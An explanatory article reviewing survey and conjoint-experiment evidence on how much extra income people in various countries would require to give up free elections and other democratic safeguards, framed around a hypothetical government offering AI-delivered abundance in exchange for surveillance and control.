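# Would people accept surveillance and control in exchange for abundance from advanced AI?

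## What would people be trading, and how is their willingness measured?

In an authoritarian bargain, citizens accept fewer political rights in exchange for income, services or order from the state. Political scientists use this idea to explain how some governments, several of them rich in oil, stay in power without elections they could lose. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could increase both what the state provides and what citizens give up. If machines did most of an economy's work, whoever controlled them could hand out far more than an oil state can, and similar machines could monitor what people write, say and do at low cost.

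Suppose a government controls the most capable AI systems and guarantees every adult three times today's average income and safe streets at night. In return, it monitors messages, purchases and movements, and no longer holds elections an opposition could win. The first half of this offer is abundance, meaning material wealth far above today's average that AI supplies and most people receive. The abundance is conditional, because people get it only if they accept the control. Wealth they would have under any government is not part of the trade, since they give up nothing for it.

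### What the offer contains

"Liberty" covers four things that a government can take away one at a time. Free elections let citizens choose and replace the national government. Civil liberties, such as free speech, protect what people say, publish and organise. Checks on the executive are the courts, legislatures and other bodies that can stop a leader from acting alone. Privacy from monitoring means that neither the state nor a company routinely records what people do. The offer above removes elections and privacy but leaves open what happens to the courts and the press. Real governments combine the four in many ways, and some hold elections while the winner rules almost without checks, so a finding about one cannot be assumed to hold for the others.

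The offer also combines three trades that discussions of AI often fail to distinguish. People could give up liberty for income, or they could give it up for safety, meaning less crime or less fear of it. Someone who would refuse the first trade might well accept the second. In the third, people would hand decisions to an AI in return for convenience or, perhaps, better decisions. This can happen without any loss of political liberty. For example, a parliament can let an AI system audit tax returns and still hold elections on schedule. Political liberty can also be lost without AI, as when a dictator cancels elections.

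*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes an extreme form of this last trade. In its scenario, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system far more intelligent than present AI, spares people the fatigue of choosing what to eat, whom to date and how to vote, in exchange for their autonomy. Researchers have begun to measure such willingness at much smaller stakes. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), respondents chose how much they would automate everyday tasks, such as adjusting the systems in a home. They rated how far they would trust an AI agent, a human worker or a mixed team to do each task, and how much they would worry that life would become less fulfilling if the AI did all of it. Answers about such tasks are weak evidence of whether people would let an AI choose their vote, but they separate trust in a machine's competence from the wish to keep an activity for oneself.

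Unlike a vote for a tax cut, a decision to give up elections cannot be reversed at the next election. Three terms describe what is at stake. A pluralistic outcome is a future in which power and values stay divided among many groups and citizens can replace their governments. Lock-in is an event that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run futures. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. Consented lock-in is lock-in that begins with the support or acquiescence of most of the people subject to it.

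### Direct questions

The easiest way to learn what people would accept is to ask them, but a direct question usually lets them endorse everything at once. The World Economic Forum's *Which freedoms are most important to you?* (2015) reports that when the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 38 countries, the vast majority called religious freedom, a free press, free speech and competitive elections important. Countries differed mainly in how many people chose "very important". Respondents can say they value elections, prosperity and public order without having to decide which they would give up first. They may also give the answer that sounds respectable.

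Polls about AI have the same weakness. Fathom, an organisation that polls Americans on AI policy, first asked respondents in the spring 2026 survey behind its *AI Governance* to rate twenty principles for a good future with AI, and 90 percent called children's safety very important. Some principles kept their support when the pollsters mentioned a drawback: 87 percent still considered accountability important when told of liability risks for companies. Agreement broke down when respondents had to choose between two things they might value. Without any trade-off, 83 percent wanted developers to slow AGI until people understood its risks better. Asked to choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control of the country's own AI path, respondents split 49 to 41. Answers therefore depend on which alternatives people are offered as well as on whether a drawback is mentioned,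 and none of Fathom's questions asked people to choose between liberty and wealth.

Forced choices can also mislead if they offer the wrong alternative. For *AI Principles* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, polled 1,004 likely American voters. Seventy-three percent preferred a statement that opens by calling for AI to increase human freedom, and 13 percent preferred a rival that made innovation the default and delayed regulation until someone had shown clear harm. Respondents were therefore not choosing between money and freedom. The institute's earlier poll, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, is more relevant. Respondents rated abundance among the top reasons to develop advanced AI and the concentration of power among the top reasons against it. But they rated the two lists separately, so we don't know whether they would accept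 abundance if it came with concentrated power.

The World Values Survey has long asked people in dozens of countries to choose whether freedom or security matters more. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) reports that in wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022, a plurality chose freedom in only five of more than sixty countries. According to *Freedom or Security*, a tabulation of the same wave on a personal website, nearly 75 percent of Americans chose freedom, the highest share in the data, while roughly 90 percent of Chinese and Indonesian respondents chose security. In the European Union, about 60 percent chose security.

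Even if most people worldwide choose security over freedom in a survey, that doesn't show they would give up elections. The question doesn't specify amounts, so a person who would give up a little freedom for a great deal of security gives the same answer as a person who would give up all of it for very little. People may also take "security" to mean protection from burglars, protection from a foreign army or a pension, and the meaning of "freedom" varies between questionnaires. *The Security Versus Freedom Dilemma* (Herranz de Rafael and Fernández-Prados, 2022) analysed a 2016 survey in which 5,920 Spaniards placed themselves on a scale from 0 (freedom) to 10 (security). The average was 6.4, a moderate lean towards security. But the "freedom" end meant full access to information, which someone could give up and still be able to vote, protest and sue the government.

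### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment is a survey in which people choose between invented societies whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their choices. Marketing researchers use the same technique to find out what buyers will pay for a larger screen or a longer warranty. The eight-country study by Adserà and colleagues is a useful example because it includes elections, safety and the respondent's own income. They ran it online in the spring of 2025 in Argentina, China, India, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Africa and the United States.

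The researchers first choose the features and the versions of each:

| Feature of the invented society | Versions |
|---|---|
| Average monthly income | Six values, from 0.7 to 1.25 times the country's real average |
| Respondent's own monthly income | Eleven values, from 0.45 to 2.25 times the invented society's average |
| National government | People choose it through free elections, or there are no free elections |
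| Health care | A public system that taxes pay for, or no public system |
| Getting ahead | Effort matters more than connections, or the reverse |
| Inequality | Three levels |
| Safety | People are rarely, occasionally or frequently afraid to walk alone at night |

A computer then draws one version of every feature for each of two societies, A and B. The respondent reads the two descriptions side by side, picks one society, rates each from 1 to 10, and then does the same for seven more pairs. With about 2,000 respondents in most countries, this gives some 32,000 descriptions per country, each marked as chosen or rejected.

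The random draw makes it possible to separate the effect of elections from the effect of income. Many real democracies are rich and safe, so a wish to live in Norway might reflect its elections or its wages. In the experiment, free elections appear with a low income as often as with a high one. If respondents still choose the societies with elections more often, the elections themselves must account for the difference.

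Researchers express that difference as the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance that a society is chosen when one feature changes and the others vary at random. Adserà and colleagues estimate it with a regression, which in simplified form is:

choice = (b₁ × elections) + (b₂ × own income) + (b₃ × safety) + the other features

"Choice" equals 1 for the society the respondent picked and 0 for the other. "Elections" equals 1 if the society has them and 0 otherwise. "Own income" is measured in units of the country's average monthly income. The full equation also has a separate constant for each pair, so it compares the two societies within a pair. Each coefficient b is an AMCE.

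From here it is a short step to a price. Take a society with free elections and remove them, and its appeal falls by b₁. Now raise the respondent's income by some amount c, and the appeal rises by b₂ × c. The respondent is indifferent, on average, when the two cancel out:

compensation required = c = b₁ ÷ b₂

The compensation required is the extra income that makes people, on average, indifferent to losing a feature. Papers often call it "willingness to pay", although here the respondent receives the money.

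In the urban Chinese sample, for example, the AMCE is 8.9 percentage points for free elections and 33.9 points for one extra average income. Dividing 8.9 by 33.9 gives 0.26, so the average respondent would need extra income of about 26 percent of the average to choose a society without free elections as readily as one with them. Adserà and colleagues set the average income at 5,000 yuan a month, which makes this about 1,300 yuan a month. The standard error is 3.6 percentage points, which puts the likely range between 19 and 33 percent. Respondents elsewhere demanded much more, and those in Argentina demanded nearly two average incomes.

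Because the regression compares the two societies within each pair, the AMCE of 8.9 points is the gap between how often people chose a society with elections and how often they chose an otherwise equal one without them. The society with elections won about 54.5 percent of these comparisons and lost 45.5 percent. Elections made a society more likely to be chosen in China, but differences in income or safety often outweighed them.

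### How far to trust the numbers

The clearest limitation is that the choices are hypothetical. Respondents who pick the society without elections keep whatever vote they had before. Adserà and colleagues write that their design recovers "revealed preferences", a term economists normally reserve for choices with real consequences. It isn't obvious which way hypothetical choices skew the results, because people with nothing at risk may be more principled or more careless than they would be in a real choice.

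There is some evidence that the estimates are unstable even within the survey. Using only the first of each person's eight pairs doubles the Chinese figure, from 26 to 52 percent of an average income, though with a much wider margin of error. Compensation is also higher in the other seven countries. Income counted for less in the first pair than over all eight, perhaps because people come to rely on the most easily compared number as they tire or learn the task.

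Forced choices are also noisy. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) gave American adults ten choices between values that an AI system might follow, and gave each choice twice with the order reversed. Among the 1,649 people kept in the analysis, the two answers agreed about 79 percent of the time. People took longer over the choices on which they switched, so the paper attributes the switching more to near-indifference than to inattention. Random switching pulls every AMCE towards zero. If it shrinks the AMCEs for elections and income by the same proportion, it cancels out when the first is divided by the second, which is a reason to trust the compensation figure somewhat more than the AMCEs behind it.

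A positive AMCE does not show that most people want the feature, because it mixes how many people want something with how strongly they want it. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents always choose a society with elections over one without. The other 60 mildly prefer a society without elections, but they choose the higher income first and consider elections only when incomes are equal. Each society's income is either high or low, with equal probability. When one society has elections and the other does not, the 60 see equal incomes half the time and choose against elections. Otherwise they choose the richer society, which has elections half the time, so on average 15 of them choose the society with elections. That society is therefore chosen 55 percent of the time, close to the Chinese result, although 60 percent of respondents would rather not have elections. The real Chinese respondents may be nothing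 like this. The example shows only that we cannot infer a referendum result from an AMCE or from the compensation calculated from it.

Respondents may also fill in what the descriptions leave out. A person who reads that a society has no free elections may reject it because they picture secret police and a censored press, although the table above mentions neither. Another may assume that a government without elections is effective. Adserà and colleagues varied income, inequality and health care separately so that respondents would not have to guess at them, but they concede that some may still see elections as a way to keep such benefits over time. The measured value of elections can therefore include much of the value people place on civil liberties, which the researchers did not intend to measure.

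The samples are skewed too. The eight-country study drew on commercial online panels with quotas for age and gender, and it covered only cities in China and India. The latest wave of the World Values Survey, by contrast, relied mainly on face-to-face interviews. When Adserà and colleagues reweighted their respondents by gender, education and age, most of the figures changed little, but the compensation figure for China fell from 26 to 18 percent of an average income. People in a one-party state may also hesitate to favour elections in an online survey. A conjoint experiment partly hides that preference, because a society with elections has six other features that could explain the choice.

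The most important limit for AI is the range of incomes respondents were shown. The highest personal income was 2.25 times the average in a society 1.25 times as rich as the real one, or about 2.8 times the country's present average. The offer of three times the average lies just outside that range, and real abundance could lie very far outside it. The 26 percent compensation figure applies to people near the middle of today's income scale and can't simply be scaled up. The formula treats every extra unit of income as equally attractive, but in the same data a rise from 2 to 2.5 times the average hardly improved people's ratings.

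### The experiment nobody seems to have run

By December 2026 no published experiment appears to have offered people AI-delivered abundance in return for control, though several studies come close. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, collected 14,866 answers on which of twelve AI futures people preferred and who should be in control if AI came to exceed human intelligence in every field. The survey ran on a website accompanying a book by Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Anyone could take part, so the respondents were probably far more interested in AI than most people. They chose among whole scenarios, and neither income nor control was varied at random, so their answers can't be used to estimate how much of one they would give up for the other.

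The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports an international consultation about the wealth that AI may create, in which participants weighed a society of jobs against one with a guaranteed income. The choice involved giving up work but not political rights. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) has the closest design to a trade in which people hand over decisions. Its respondents read about the use of AI in welfare, tax or bail decisions. Every text about AI mentioned the benefits, and some added a warning, for instance that outsiders cannot see how the system reaches its decisions. The study then measured people's sense of control, their trust in government and their willingness to delegate. The benefits described were limited to better administration and did not include a new standard of living.

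The remaining evidence comes from conjoint experiments on whole societies, in which respondents weigh income and safety against political rights. These experiments do not involve AI, so it is unknown whether people care where the money comes from. Some might trust a payment from machines less than a wage, and others might see less reason to fear a government that no longer needs their labour or their taxes. None of the seven features in the eight-country study covers how long the arrangement would last or whether citizens could undo it, so a respondent who chose the society without elections has not agreed to live in it for good.

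## How much extra income would make people give up free elections?

Before the eight-country experiment, the same three researchers ran a smaller version in three democracies. Across the two studies, the extra income people required to give up free elections ranged from about a quarter of the average income in urban China to well over twice the average income in France. Some of that range reflects real differences between populations, and the rest comes from the method, mainly whether the researchers asked people to choose between options or rate them, and how much income they offered.

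### Brazil, France and the United States

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed about 2,000 people online in each country in the autumn and winter of 2021–22. They designed the samples to match each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw seven pairs of invented societies, picked one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The descriptions covered the same features as in the later experiment, but did not include safety.

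Elections influenced choices more than any other feature. They raised the chance that respondents chose a society by about 40 percentage points in Brazil and France and by more than 50 in the United States. Public health insurance had nearly as large an effect in France, about 35 points, but only about 15 in Brazil and the United States.

The paper's main estimates, which are based on the ratings, are that the average respondent would need extra income worth 168 percent of the national average in Brazil, 219 percent in the United States and 236 percent in France to give up free elections. The French figure has a standard error of 57 points, so the likely range runs from about 125 to nearly 350 percent, and the differences between the three countries may be due to chance. The University of Barcelona's *Citizens would only give up free elections* summarises the result as a threefold rise in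 income. That is about right for total income, because someone on the average income who received the compensation would end up with between 2.7 and 3.4 times the average.

Personal incomes in the 2023 study ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so two societies never differed by more than 0.45 of an average income. The estimated compensation is roughly four to five times that gap. Adserà and colleagues measured the effect of income within this narrow range and extended the result in a straight line to larger incomes. The one departure from a straight line they tested for was a stronger reaction to losses than to gains, and they did not find it. If extra income matters less to people as they get richer, the true compensation is higher than the estimate. But the estimate could also be too high, because respondents may have ignored income differences that looked small. Respondents'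 choices between societies imply larger compensation than their ratings do. One extra average income raised the chance of choosing a society by only about 10 percentage points, which implies compensation of around four average incomes in Brazil and France and five in the United States.

### The minority that preferred no elections

Each person rated fourteen societies, which is enough for a rough estimate of their preferences. At least three in four respondents gave elections a positive weight, and about one in five gave them a negative one. Most people in the negative group opposed elections only weakly, and some probably got a negative estimate by chance because they rated so few societies. For about 3 percent of all respondents, dislike of elections made up more than a fifth of everything that influenced their ratings. Negative weights were more common among younger and less educated respondents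 and among opponents of globalisation.

The researchers then used the individual estimates to simulate votes between a society with elections and one without. When the two were otherwise identical, about 75 percent backed the society with elections. For a majority to prefer the society without elections, its personal and national income had to be about 400 percent higher in the simulations for Brazil and France, and about 500 percent higher in the simulation for the United States.

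People needed much less extra income to choose a society without elections when it also offered other benefits. In France, a slight majority chose one with no extra income when it had public health insurance and rewarded effort, while the democratic society had no such insurance and did not reward effort. Brazilians switched when the society without elections had both advantages, was also more equal, and offered incomes 200 percent higher. Americans needed the same package with incomes 300 percent higher. A government offering abundance from AI would probably promise health care along with money, so the French result may be a better guide to such an offer than the compensation figures. But that result depends on the democratic society lacking public health insurance, and few French voters would expect a real democracy to lack it.

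Adserà and colleagues conclude that support for democracy is robust in middle- and high-income countries, and that an organised minority threatens it more than a gradual loss of public support does. The first claim fits their data for the three countries they studied, but none of these was in Asia, where their next experiment produced much lower figures.

### Eight countries in 2025

The 2026 study offered a much wider range of incomes than the 2023 one and covered 13,457 people after data cleaning. The table shows how free elections affected people's choices, followed by four estimates of the extra income they would require to give up free elections, each as a percentage of their country's average monthly income.

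| Country | Respondents | Election AMCE (points) | Median respondent, from choices | Average, from choices | Average, from ratings | Average, from first pair of choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1,192 | 48.0 | 170% | 196% | 186% | 237% |
| United States | 1,961 | 26.2 | 119% | 125% | 110% | 216% |
| Mexico | 1,713 | 28.8 | 90% | 104% | 96% | 254% |
| South Africa | 1,950 | 23.5 | 80% | 96% | 70% | 154% |
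| Philippines | 1,949 | 18.5 | 67% | 78% | 62% | 302% |
| India (urban) | 1,966 | 9.9 | 46% | 58% | 61% | 145% |
| Singapore | 797 | 14.6 | 41% | 43% | 49% | 114% |
| China (urban) | 1,929 | 8.9 | 27% | 26% | 31% | 52% |

The three columns of averages use the compensation formula from the previous section. For the median, Adserà and colleagues used a machine-learning method called a causal forest. It groups respondents by 41 characteristics, such as age, income, religiosity and trust, and estimates how strongly elections and income influence the choices of similar people. Dividing one estimate by the other gives a predicted compensation for each respondent, and the table reports each country's median prediction. At the median, an American on the average income of $6,000 a month would want about $7,100 more to give up free elections.

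According to the paper's abstract, the average American would want twice the country's average income to give up free elections, which is well above the 110 to 125 percent in the paper's main estimates. The abstract doesn't specify which measure this is. The closest match is the 216 percent from the first pair alone, though someone on an average income who received 119 percent more would also end up with about twice the average. The introduction gives "roughly two and three times" average income for Argentina and the United States, which doesn't match any of the main estimates for Americans. The median is the safest figure to compare across countries because a few extreme respondents can't move it far. The first-pair figures are the least reliable, and the one for the Philippines has a standard error of about 150 points.

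The ranking also depends on the unit of compensation. The election AMCE is almost the same in China and India, but compensation is about twice as high in India because an extra average income influenced Indian choices only half as much as Chinese ones. Singapore ranks second from the bottom when compensation is measured in average incomes, at less than half of one. But in dollars adjusted for local prices, the average Singaporean would want about $6,500 a month, close to the $7,500 for Americans and far above the $360 for Chinese people. A government that wanted to buy out its citizens' votes would have to pay that amount, so Singaporeans would be expensive to persuade.

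The United States is the only country in both studies, and its ratings-based figure fell from 219 percent to 110 percent. Americans may have come to value elections less between 2021 and 2025, but the change in design could explain the drop by itself. When one society can offer nearly nine times as much income as another, income decides more of the choices, leaving fewer to be decided by elections. The American results fit that explanation, since the effect of elections on choices roughly halved while the effect of one extra average income roughly doubled. The later study also used a different survey company and added safety, which draws some of respondents' attention away from elections. The order of the eight countries is more trustworthy than any single figure because people in all eight answered the same questions in the same season.

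### Which feature decides first

Averages can hide deal-breakers, so Adserà and colleagues also built a decision tree for each country. The method starts with every description that respondents saw and finds the single question that best separates the chosen societies from the rejected ones, such as "Does it have free elections?" or "Is personal income below 0.89 of the average?" The method then repeats the search within each of the two groups that the question creates, and stops when further questions no longer help to predict choices.

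In Argentina and the United States, elections came first and income second. In Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa, income came first and elections second. In China and India, income came first and safety second, while in Singapore safety came first and income second.

In the Argentine tree, respondents chose only 30 percent of the societies that had no elections and a personal income below 0.89 of the average, but 68 percent of those with elections and an income of at least 0.84. Elections were not a requirement even in Argentina. Respondents still chose 55 percent of the societies without them if income was above the 0.89 threshold, health care was public and people were not frequently afraid at night. In the United States, they chose 53 percent of the societies without elections that had a decent income and reasonable safety. Half of the rival societies also lacked elections, so these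 shares overstate how often people would choose such a society over a democracy.

In the Chinese tree, elections mattered only in societies where people were frequently afraid and personal income was between 0.89 and 1.6 times the average. Respondents chose 51 percent of such societies if they had elections and 45 percent if they did not. Where people were less often afraid and income was above 0.89 times the average, the tree did not split on elections, and respondents chose 62 percent of societies.

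The order of the questions partly reflects the study's design. Income could take 66 values, and the method could split that range at the most useful point, while elections were either present or absent. A narrower range of incomes would probably have moved elections earlier in the order. The order also depends somewhat on the measure. When the researchers built the trees from ratings, elections came first in Mexico too.

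### Lasting culture or present regime?

To find out why people value elections differently, Adserà and colleagues pooled the predicted effect of elections for all 13,457 respondents and calculated how much of the variation each respondent characteristic explained. Because characteristics overlap, the share attributed to each depends on the order in which they enter the calculation, so the researchers averaged over 1,500 random orders. The respondent's country accounted for 53.6 percent of the explained variation in the effect of elections. It accounted for only 28 percent for the effect of income and 30 percent for the effect of safety.

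The 53.6 percent is country's share of the variation that the researchers could explain, and it describes predictions from a model that they fitted to each country separately. It doesn't mean that nationality accounts for half of the difference between any two people. Country's share was 82.2 percent when the researchers used only seven basic characteristics. It fell when they added 34 more, mostly because the longer list explains more of the differences between people within a country, which shrinks every other share. As a proportion of all the variation, country's contribution fell only from about 53 to 45 percent, so the added characteristics account for less of what looks like nationality than the drop in its share suggests.

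One explanation for the low Asian figures is lasting cultural differences. On this view, communities pass down ideas about authority and individual rights, perhaps rooted in traditions such as Confucianism, and people with different ideas would disagree about elections even if they had the same income. The data offer some support. Income can't explain the ranking, because Singapore is rich and near the bottom while Argentina is much poorer and at the top. Experience of voting doesn't explain it either. India has held competitive national elections since the 1950s, yet elections influenced urban Indians about as little as they influenced urban Chinese.

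The rival explanation is that people answer from experience and information under their present government. A society without free elections resembles the one a respondent in Shanghai already lives in, while the same words may suggest a coup to a respondent in Ohio. The American is considering the loss of something familiar and the Chinese respondent the absence of something untried, so identical wording may measure different things. State control of the media could also keep people from learning what elections might do for them. Argentina's high figure fits this account, because many Argentines remember the military dictatorship that ended in 1983. The Philippines fits less well, because its own dictatorship ended in 1986 and yet its median compensation is less than half of Argentina's.

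Some results fit both explanations. Respondents who thought their fellow citizens were not ready for democracy valued elections less, and this link barely weakened when the researchers compared people only with others in the same country. People could have learned that belief from their government or parents, or formed it by watching their neighbours, and the survey did not record which. Respondents who saw their society as safe also valued elections less, but that link shrank by about three-quarters in comparisons within countries. It mostly arises because people in Singapore and China, the countries whose residents feel safest, also care less about elections.

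The data can separate the effect of country from the effects of age, education, income and the other measured characteristics, but they can't separate culture from regime, because each country has only one combination of the two. The country effect also includes anything else that differs across borders, such as how the questions were translated and who joins online panels. Adserà and colleagues accept that their analysis was not designed to find the sources of these differences. They suggest that weak demand for elections may help to explain why China has not democratised, but the causation could also run the other way, since decades without elections may have weakened the demand. A better test would compare populations that share much of their culture but live under different governments, such as those of mainland China and Taiwan, or question the same people before and after a change of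 regime.

If culture explains the gap, Americans and Argentines would go on asking for large sums, and the low Chinese figure is little help in predicting what they would accept. If the present regime explains it, the compensation people require could fall in any country that went without elections for long enough. Even if people first demanded a large sum to give up elections, each later generation might then accept less.

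### The highest income anyone saw

The highest personal income in the 2026 study was about 2.8 times today's national average. If all descriptions were equally likely, one in 13 offered more than twice the average and one in 66 offered the maximum. An Argentine on an average income who received the median compensation of 170 percent would have 2.7 times the average, close to that maximum.

Abundance from AI could mean ten times today's income or more, but the two studies only asked respondents to weigh elections against comfortable salaries. Taken literally, the compensation formula implies that a tenfold income would be several times what it would take to persuade the average respondent in all eight countries to give up elections. But the formula doesn't account for extra income mattering less to people as they get richer. The 2023 simulations of 400 and 500 percent increases don't either,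 and they extrapolate from data in which no personal income exceeded 1.25 times the average.

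## Which freedoms do people give up first?

A ruler who wants more power rarely has to abolish elections. Governments in Hungary and Poland kept holding votes while they gradually weakened the courts and the media, which political scientists call democratic backsliding. The experiments by Adserà and colleagues could not show how people would react to such a change, because elections were the only political right in their invented societies. Later experiments by other researchers listed elections, free speech and checks on the executive separately. In every one that included elections, people were least willing to give up elections and far more willing to give up any single check on the executive. None of these experiments covered privacy from monitoring, which people would also risk in a bargain over AI.

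### Elections, speech and checks in 32 countries

Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues (2026), in *Elections Without Constraints?*, asked 35,281 people in 32 countries, half of them autocracies, which of two invented countries they would rather live in. They ran the surveys between December 2022 and May 2023 and recruited respondents through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Each invented country either had or lacked free and fair elections, free speech and constraints on its leader. Each was also either prosperous or facing economic hardship, and the countries varied in crime, equal pay for men and women, and ethnic diversity.

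Free and fair elections raised the chance that respondents chose a country by 16 percentage points, and prosperity raised it by 15. Free speech mattered slightly less than prosperity, and constraints on the leader mattered much less. Low crime had no significant effect.

The 16-point effect that Neundorf and colleagues found is not directly comparable to the 48 points that Adserà and colleagues found in Argentina, because the two teams calculated the effect differently. Adserà and colleagues compared the two societies within each pair. Neundorf and colleagues averaged over all pairs, including those where elections could not decide the choice because both countries had them or neither did. If such pairs made up half the total, respondents chose the country with elections about 66 percent of the time when the other country had none. That is a gap of about 32 points (66 minus 34) on the scale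 that Adserà and colleagues used.

Neundorf and colleagues also counted how many of the three political features each country had. Adding one feature moved choices less than prosperity did, but adding two moved them by about 25 points, more than prosperity did. Many people would therefore accept the loss of one feature in return for prosperity but resist the loss of two. However, the count treats all three features alike. A pair that includes elections probably outweighs prosperity by more than the average suggests, while free speech and constraints on the leader together may barely outweigh it. Respondents saw only a general description of the economy, with no sum of money, so we can't work out from these results how much income would change their minds.

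The clearest difference between countries was between the oldest democracies and the rest. Political features had effects about 10 points larger in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia than elsewhere. Respondents in these three countries also reacted more strongly to every kind of feature, by about 5 points on average, so perhaps half of the gap is unrelated to democracy. All three countries are also rich and mainly English-speaking, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the age of their democracies alone.

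People in autocracies reacted less to every feature than people in younger democracies, and free speech mattered less to them. But they did not clearly care less about democracy relative to prosperity and safety, which counts a little against the idea that living without free elections makes people stop wanting them. However, the sample came mostly from countries where English or Spanish is widely understood, and it left out China, where Adserà and colleagues found the weakest demand. In some countries it also included too many educated and politically interested people, although the main results held across the demographic groups the researchers compared.

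### The compensation required for each safeguard

*The value of liberal democracy* (Ferrer, Hernández and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each democratic safeguard is worth to people in income. Between May and July 2024, the researchers surveyed 12,900 people in seven countries, each of whom compared five pairs of invented countries. The descriptions covered elections, five other democratic principles and the respondent's own income. In the undemocratic versions of those five principles, the government censored critical media, restricted its opponents' demonstrations, ignored court rulings that went against its interests, bypassed parliament when it needed to decide quickly, or bent the law to solve pressing problems.

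The table shows how much compensation people would require to give up each principle, as a percentage of the country's average monthly income. The figures come from respondents' ratings of the invented countries.

| Country | Free and fair elections | Media free to criticise | Government obeys courts | Government follows the law | Parliament controls decisions | Opponents free to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
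| Hungary | 72 | 39 | 38 | 40 | 20 | 24 |
| Israel | 90 | 41 | 36 | 22 | 13 | 16 |
| Poland | 96 | 62 | 51 | 29 | 37 | 28 |
| Portugal | 60 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 23 | 17 |
| Spain | 102 | 62 | 64 | 59 | 43 | 48 |
| Sweden | 197 | 132 | 90 | 29 | 48 | 48 |
| United Kingdom | 72 | 38 | 35 | 29 | 22 | 23 |

Parliamentary control and the right to demonstrate were among the freedoms respondents would give up for the least extra income. The average Israeli respondent would accept a government that sometimes bypassed parliament for 13 percent more income, or about $480 a month after adjusting for local prices. In every country surveyed, respondents required the most compensation to give up elections, usually followed by media freedom or government obedience to the courts.

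In Ferrer and colleagues' figures, elections were worth at least twice as much as any other principle only in Israel, although the paper says this was consistently the case. In the other six countries, elections were worth between 1.5 and 1.9 times as much as the second most valued principle. Spain and Sweden were the only countries where respondents, on average, would need their income to more than double to give up free elections, although the paper says this of most respondents. The Swedish figure is uncertain, with a likely range from about 100 to 300 percent.

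The estimates are more reliable for the principles that people would give up for less money. The experiment used the same narrow range of incomes as the 2021–22 study by Adserà and colleagues, so two countries never differed by more than 45 percent of an average income. All seven estimates for elections exceed that limit, so they assume that a linear trend continues beyond the incomes tested. Of the 35 estimates for the other principles, 25 fall below the limit. We can therefore be fairly confident that modest sums would compensate the average respondent for losing one of these other safeguards, at least in a hypothetical choice, but much less confident about how much would compensate them for losing elections.

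The wording may explain some of the ranking. In the descriptions, the government had an excuse for bypassing parliament (the need for speed) and for bending the law (pressing problems). It had none for censoring the media, and it ignored the courts only to serve its own interest. Respondents may have been more forgiving where they saw a reason, so the low figures for parliament could partly reflect tolerance of emergency action. But rulers who weaken parliaments usually offer such excuses, so the wording is realistic in that respect.

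Compensation for giving up elections was also much lower in six of these countries than the 168 to 236 percent that Adserà and colleagues estimated for Brazil, the United States and France. The countries differ, but the study design probably also explains part of the gap. Ferrer and colleagues described the press and the courts separately from elections, so respondents had less reason to assume that a country without elections would also have censorship and obedient judges.

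Hungary and the United Kingdom have almost identical figures for elections, the media, the courts and parliament. Yet in 2024 the research project Varieties of Democracy classified the United Kingdom as a liberal democracy and Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds elections without the freedoms that would make them fair. This comparison shows no sign that living through democratic backsliding changes how much people value these safeguards.

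Six of the seven countries are European, but the ranking also holds elsewhere. *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* (Chu, Williamson and Yeung, 2025) reports one experiment run in six countries, including Egypt, India and Japan. Respondents generally preferred a poorer country with free elections to a richer one without them. They also valued civil liberties and checks on the executive, but gave these up more readily and for more kinds of benefit.

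### One safeguard at a time

Ferrer and colleagues also used the ratings to estimate each respondent's preferences and simulated how much extra income would lead a majority to accept a country without a given principle. In most countries, about 50 percent more income was enough for a majority to accept a country that lacked one of the three checks on government (the courts, parliament and the law). For free elections, the figure was about 100 percent in five countries, 250 percent in Spain and 300 percent in Sweden.

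People required much more income to accept losing several safeguards at once than to accept losing one. For a country that had lost all three checks, a majority needed between 75 and 135 percent more income in Hungary, Israel, Poland and Portugal, 185 percent more in the United Kingdom and 260 percent more in Spain and Sweden. People valued each safeguard less than elections, but when censored media and restricted demonstrations were added to the three lost checks, the required increase exceeded the amount for elections in all seven countries and reached about 500 percent in Sweden.

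Ferrer and colleagues infer that rulers will meet less resistance if they remove safeguards one at a time. That seems plausible, but their experiment did not test it. The simulation adds up each person's estimates for the individual safeguards, so removing several always costs more than removing one of them. If a ruler removed three safeguards in three steps and paid people 50 percent more income each time, the total would be 150 percent, about what removing them together would cost. Going step by step saves money only if people stop demanding compensation for earlier losses, perhaps because they get used to them or forget them. Testing this would require following the same people through a series of losses, but each respondent in this experiment saw unconnected countries.

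If AI raised incomes by half every few years, a government could weaken one institution during each rise and present the new income as the benefit. Much of that income might have arrived under any government, in which case it would not compensate people for what they lost. People would find this hard to judge, because they could not observe what their income would have been with those institutions intact.

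In these simulations, a majority in five of the seven countries would accept the loss of all three checks in exchange for three times the average income. In Spain and Sweden, a majority would not accept that offer. Both results are extrapolations, because the income offered is far above any that respondents saw.

### Principles, benefits and party loyalty

All these results average over invented countries with good and bad economies. Mortenson and Nisbet (2025), in *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*, asked whether Americans keep their democratic principles when the economy does badly. In August 2024 they showed 623 people five pairs of countries and asked which country in each pair came closer to an ideal democracy. The countries varied in political equality, the rule of law, freedom of expression and economic well-being, but the descriptions did not mention elections.

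Each feature had three versions: the country treated everyone equally or met everyone's needs, it favoured people like the respondent, or it put them at a disadvantage. On average, respondents preferred the equal version of every feature. For the economy, this meant they preferred a country where everyone's needs were met to one where people like them were wealthy. An offer of abundance for everyone would therefore probably attract more support than one limited to a favoured group.

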